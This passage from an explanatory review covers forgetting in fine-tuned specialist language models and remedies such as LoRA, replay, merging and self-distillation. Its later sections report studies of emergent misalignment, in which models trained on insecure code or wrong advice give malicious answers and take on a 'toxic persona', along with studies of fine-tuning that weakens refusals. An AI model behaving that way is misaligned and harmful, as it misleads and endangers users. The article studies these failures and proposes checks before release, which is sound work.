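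The wrong answers in *MIXSD* support the same conclusion. After ordinary fine-tuning on invented facts, about half of a small model's errors on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, contained invented people or places from the training set. Another 48% were short formulaic replies with no reasoning. Only 0.4% were real attempts to answer the question.

Professional training does less harm than these experiments suggest. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert et al., 2025) compared almost 30 widely used models with the versions they came from, and mostly found low to moderate forgetting. Instruction tuning did the most damage to answers about culture and general knowledge. Models trained on *s1* or *LIMO*, which have about a thousand examples each, hardly changed. Those trained on large amounts of narrow material, such as worked solutions to programming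 problems, lost more, and much of the loss came from failing to follow the prompt. One model trained on code would answer a question about an American president and then add a program, so it may well have kept its knowledge of presidents.

### A specialist that stops reading its documents

Some losses affect the job the model was trained for. In *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare*, Abonizio, Lopes and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining Qwen2.5 14B, a chat model, on rewritten versions of the 178 clinical guidelines of Brazil's public health system. Four other models rewrote the guidelines, about 5.4 million tokens, as paraphrases, encyclopaedia articles and questions with answers, 70 million tokens in all.

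Specialisation raised the model's accuracy from 27.9% to 86.3% on open questions about guidelines for which it had seen no practice questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the general models tested, scored 80.0%. But the model's average on five tests outside the guidelines fell from 68.8% to 64.1%, and instruction following fell most, from 79.7% to 69.3%.

The researchers also had the model judge clinical statements, half of them true and half false. The original model called 49.9% of them true. Continued pretraining raised this to 58.9%, possibly because guidelines and articles mostly affirm things. The model would then be more likely to agree with a clinician who types in a wrong dose.

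Retrieval did not fix the problem. With passages from the guidelines in the prompt, the original model judged 88–90% of the statements correctly, depending on the search method, while the specialised model judged only 71–74% correctly. The specialised model seems to have overridden the evidence in the passages. They still improved its answers to open questions, so it could still use them. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts raised the accuracy with passages to 94–95% and lowered the share of "true" verdicts to 53.0%.

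*MIXSD* reports a more extreme case. Its smallest model, with 1.7 billion weights, answered every question correctly when the prompt listed the relevant facts. After fine-tuning on those same facts, it answered 9% correctly. A firm that plans to train a model and also connect it to a document store should test the two together.

### Does LoRA protect the old abilities?

LoRA leaves the original weights frozen, and many practitioners expect it to protect what the model already knew. That expectation rests largely on *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, in which Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on code and on mathematics, either with LoRA or by updating every weight. They measured forgetting with three tests of common sense and school science. After 20 billion tokens of code, the model with every weight updated solved 26.3% of the HumanEval coding problems and averaged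 54.5% on the three general tests. The best LoRA model solved 22.4% and averaged 61.7%.

In mathematics, by contrast, the two methods caused about the same amount of forgetting after continued pretraining on mathematical web pages (61.3% and 61.6% on the general tests), but the fully trained model scored 29.3% on school mathematics problems and the LoRA model only 20.3%.

Liu and colleagues argue that the comparison was incomplete. Biderman's team picked the learning rate at which each method learned best, but full training at a lower rate, like LoRA, learns less and forgets less. Liu and colleagues tried a range of rates on GPT-2, a small early model, and on Llama 2 7B. For every LoRA model, they found a model from full training that had learned at least as much and forgotten less, as long as they used the same kind of optimizer as in pretraining.

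Other results are mixed, but they seldom favour LoRA once the comparison holds learning equal:

- In *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026), the two methods learned almost the same number of new medical exam questions. LoRA forgot 50.4% of those the model had known, and full training 46.5%.
- In *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025), they forgot about equally.
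- *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports less forgetting with LoRA at equal fit, but more at high learning rates. There the add-on creates strong new directions in the weight matrices that the original model did not have.
- *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) has the best result for LoRA. BERT, an older and much smaller kind of language model, learned several tasks in turn and forgot 19.9 points with full training and 0.6 with LoRA. Yet its final average accuracy was lower with LoRA, 59.5% against 64.5%.

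The Brazilian experiment is the closest to what a hospital or law firm would do. In it, LoRA scored lower than full training on both the guideline questions (77.1% against 86.3%) and the outside tests (61.1% against 64.1%). LoRA takes less compute than full training, and a firm can switch the add-on off to get the original model back for requests outside the field. But LoRA does not reliably prevent forgetting while the add-on is on.

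### Replay, merging and the model's own words

Replay restores the missing corrections by mixing general text into the specialised training. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, measured how much of it a model needs. They combined 12 fields, five model sizes, five amounts of field text (from 300,000 to 30 million tokens) and five shares of replay, which made 1,500 runs. One formula fitted the results closely:

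loss on general text = loss before + A × Dᵝ ÷ ((1 + B × p) × N)ᵅ + E,

where D is the number of tokens of field text, N the number of weights, p the share of replay, and the other letters are constants for each field. Forgetting grows with the amount of field text and shrinks with the size of the model. Replay acts as if the model were larger. For medical abstracts B is 523, so 1% of replay has the effect of multiplying the model's size by 6.2, which cuts the growing term to about a quarter. For court opinions the multiplier is 3.6.

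In these runs, 1% replay almost stopped the forgetting without hurting performance in the new field, though it required extra training steps. Sometimes it improved that performance, because it slowed overfitting. But the largest model had 1.27 billion weights, none of the models had been instruction-tuned, and the team measured next-word prediction rather than abilities.

Abonizio and colleagues used far more replay, with less success. When half of the training mixture was English web text, their model scored 80.0% on the guideline questions, down from 86.3%, while the outside average barely changed (64.3% against 64.1%). They suspect that Portuguese replay would have worked better. Another likely reason is that web pages cannot refresh instruction following, which the model learned in a later stage of training. A team that starts from a chat model should probably include ordinary requests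 and answers in its replay data.

Merging averages the old and new weights, which pulls the model back towards where it started and needs no extra data. *MergeBench* (2025) found that the closer a merged model stays to the base, the less it forgets. *Model Merging* (2026) describes the practice as common but little studied. Chen and colleagues used merging to recover most of the general ability that Thomson had lost in continued pretraining. But Harmon and colleagues found that even a small share of the old weights worsened Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, a model trained on code, and one of two reasoning models.

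Harmon's team suggests that the weights had moved too far apart, and the valley picture makes this plausible, since the average of two points is still low when they share a valley but may be on a ridge when they don't. Chen and colleagues also trained their merged model further, which would have repaired some damage, whereas Harmon's team tested its merges without further training. Merging is therefore worth testing at several proportions.

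Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model to imitate answers in someone else's wording, so each unusual phrase changes the weights as much as the new fact does. *MIXSD* instead has the model write its own training answers. At each token, it samples either from the model with the correct answer in its prompt or, with probability λ, from the model without it. A training sentence about the K40's torque, for instance, would be phrased much as the model would phrase it anyway, with "48" as the main unexpected token. In ordinary training answers, 27–42% of the tokens were ones the model had given a probability below about 0.03%. With MixSD at λ = 0.3, the share was 4–8%.

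Before fine-tuning, Qwen3 8B averaged 72.2% on five tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge. After ordinary fine-tuning, it recalled all the invented facts but averaged only 46.1% on those tests. With MixSD and λ at 0.5, it recalled 97% of the facts and averaged 72.4%. Raising λ to 0.7 cut recall to 73%, presumably because the model's old guess too often replaced the new answer. With MixSD, the smallest model's average still fell from 56.5% to 40.3%, compared with 14.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. MixSD resembles the self-distillation of Kaplan and colleagues, which also kept the model close to its own earlier output. The largest model tested had 8 billion weights, and the recall test covered the facts only in the form in which the model had learned them.

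In this table, each arrow runs from ordinary full-weight training to training with the remedy.

| Remedy | Experiment | New learning | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Code documents, Llama 2 7B | 26.3% → 22.4% | 54.5% → 61.7% |
| LoRA | Brazilian guidelines, Qwen2.5 14B | 86.3% → 77.1% | 64.1% → 61.1% |
| Replay, half of the mixture | Brazilian guidelines, Qwen2.5 14B | 86.3% → 80.0% | 64.1% → 64.3% |
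| Replay, 1% of the mixture | Twelve fields, small models | Almost no cost | Most of the loss prevented |
| Merging, then further training | Thomson | Better than skipping the new text | Most of the loss recovered |
| MixSD, λ = 0.5 | Invented facts, Qwen3 8B | 100% → 97% | 46.1% → 72.4% |

### How to measure what has gone

Before training starts, the team chooses a set of general tests and runs the base model on them. After training, it runs the specialised model on the same tests with the same prompts, settings and grading program. Running the unchanged base model twice shows how much scores vary by chance.

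Averages are not enough, because gains on some questions cancel losses on others. A model that has forgotten one drug interaction does not make up for it by learning another. Harmon and colleagues therefore compare answers question by question and correct for guessing. On questions with k options, the share that flips from right to wrong by luck alone is about

(1 − accuracy before) ÷ (k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after).

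Suppose that a model answers 80% of 1,000 four-option questions correctly before training and 78% after. The average drops by only two points, but 60 right answers became wrong and 40 wrong ones became right. Some of these changes are due to luck. With k options, a guesser misses k − 1 times for every hit, so the share of lucky hits before training is about 0.20 ÷ 3. Multiplying this by 0.22, the share of wrong answers after training, and by 1,000 questions gives about 15 lucky changes in each direction. The model has therefore lost about 45 questions that it really could answer, more than twice the net drop of 20.

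An average over different tests can mislead in the same way. *HyperRepair* uses a small add-on that corrects a specialised model's output and switches off when the prompt belongs to the model's field. Averaged over all the general tests, the repaired models reached 93.4% of the base models' score. The repaired model tuned on contract clauses had a multiple-choice average slightly above its base model's, but it scored only 34.8% on HumanEval, compared with the base model's 56.1%.

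The fixed set should therefore include tasks that require the model to write. Instruction following should have its own test, since it fell most in Brazil and accounted for most of the general losses that Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues found in four of their six medical models. The set should also cover any language the users write in, and questions whose answers are in a supplied document.

### Harmless data and weaker refusals

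A chat model refuses dangerous requests because its developer trained it to do so in the short stages after pretraining. Qi and colleagues (2023) found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless instruction data could weaken those refusals, although less than harmful data did. Li and Lee, in a 2024 study listed by Harmon and colleagues, found that continued pretraining of finished chat models also damaged their alignment, meaning how well they kept to the behaviour their developers wanted.

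The likely reason is the same as for instruction following. Refusal is learned late and with relatively little training, and a specialist model's training set consists of questions with full answers. If no example in it shows a refusal, nothing in the data counteracts a shift towards answering everything. The Qi experiments used general instruction sets, so they give no rate for a medical, legal or financial model. The damage will vary with the base model and the length of training, so a team has to measure it on its own model.

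### When wrong advice in one field spreads to others

Fine-tuning on flawed data in one domain can also change a model's behaviour in others. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests whose answers contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to some questions unrelated to programming, a behaviour the paper calls emergent misalignment. This did not happen when the training requests asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. So the flawed code alone did not cause the change. What it implied about whoever was supplying it also mattered.

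In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) repeated the experiment with advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and personal finance, and made correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong sets of answers for each field. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set and asked it 44 unrelated questions. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent or promoted something illegal or unethical. A model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

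Every set of wrong advice had this effect, to a similar degree across fields. None of the correct sets did, which rules out fine-tuning on a narrow subject as the cause. The subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than the obviously wrong ones. Starting from a version of GPT-4o without safety training made little difference.

Others have since found high rates of misaligned answers in open-weight models. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its rate from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on a separate honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), training Olmo 3 7B on wrong advice about cars, careers or education raised its rate from under 5% to over 40%. Questions about safety and harm drew the most bad answers, but questions about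 everyday personal matters drew them too.

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal state into separate features, in this case 2.1 million. They picked the thousand features whose activity rose most after training on wrong advice, then strengthened or weakened each one to see which changed the model's behaviour. The feature they named the "toxic persona" had the strongest effect. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed them.

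On this account, a model learns in pretraining to continue text by many kinds of speaker, some of them malicious. A malicious or reckless speaker would give bad advice, so the easiest way for the model to fit thousands of examples of bad advice is to adopt that character in general. The reinforcement learning experiments support this. OpenAI's o3-mini became misaligned when a grader rewarded it for inaccurate answers, even though it was shown no examples of them. In its written reasoning, it sometimes took on another character, such as a "bad boy persona".

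Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment* that fine-tuning shifted the model's internal state in similar directions on the training questions and on unrelated ones, which is consistent with a single general change of character. The damage varied between questions, and the original model's internal state on reading a question partly predicted how badly the tuned model would answer it.

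However, the character may not be simple. When the *Activation Steering* experiment pushed its misaligned Llama towards honesty, the model scored higher on honesty than the original, but more than a fifth of its answers were still misaligned.

### What this means for expert data

These training sets were deliberately wrong throughout. A hospital's data will be mostly right, with some honest mistakes, and the evidence on such data is more reassuring. Wang and colleagues found that the effect of mixing right and wrong answers depends on the share that are wrong. Naturally written human data caused broad misalignment only if the tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

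Repeated errors are a greater worry. A faulty prompt can put the same unsafe shortcut into thousands of generated answers. A set of old client letters may repeatedly recommend whatever paid the adviser best. An answer key for reinforcement learning may reward outdated treatment. In each case the data gives consistently bad advice, much like the data used in the experiments. The subtle cases did the most damage there, and a reviewer outside the field will miss them. So the harm from weak expert data goes beyond wrong answers in the field.

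Mixing in good data helps. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), half of each training set was ordinary conversation and the other half was harmful advice on finance, medicine or extreme sports. Only one of the six models became clearly misaligned, and 18% of its answers were misaligned, give or take 8 points. The damage is also reversible, at least in the laboratory. Wang and colleagues restored normal behaviour in a model trained on insecure code by fine-tuning it on 200 good examples. A team that finds the problem should still correct the data, because a model that has only been patched keeps whatever wrong advice it learned.

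### Checks before release

A team can run all of these checks on the base model and the specialised one with the same settings.

1. Run the fixed general tests, compare them question by question, and read a sample of the answers that the model used to get right. Reading them shows whether the model has lost the knowledge or has just stopped answering in the required form.
2. Test the model with the document store it will use, including documents that contradict what it learned in training. Add a balanced set of true and false statements, to see whether it has become too ready to agree.
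3. Put to both models a list of requests that the base model refuses, and a second list of legitimate requests that sound alarming, such as a nurse's question about the toxic dose of a painkiller. The first list shows whether refusals have weakened and the second whether the model now refuses too much.
4. Ask open questions from outside the field and have a second model grade the answers for harmful intent. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a usable protocol, with 56 questions, a score for each answer, and a cut-off of 30 below which it counts as misaligned. Ten answers to each question make 560. If none is misaligned, the true rate is probably below about 0.5%. The results need reporting for each question, since the damage is uneven, and a person should read the worst answers, as Wang and colleagues did.
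5. Have experts who did not write the training data check a random sample of it. If 300 examples contain no serious error, the rate in the whole set is probably under 1%. They should look hardest for the same mistake occurring twice.
6. Repeat the first four checks after any later round of training or merging, because each one changes the weights again.
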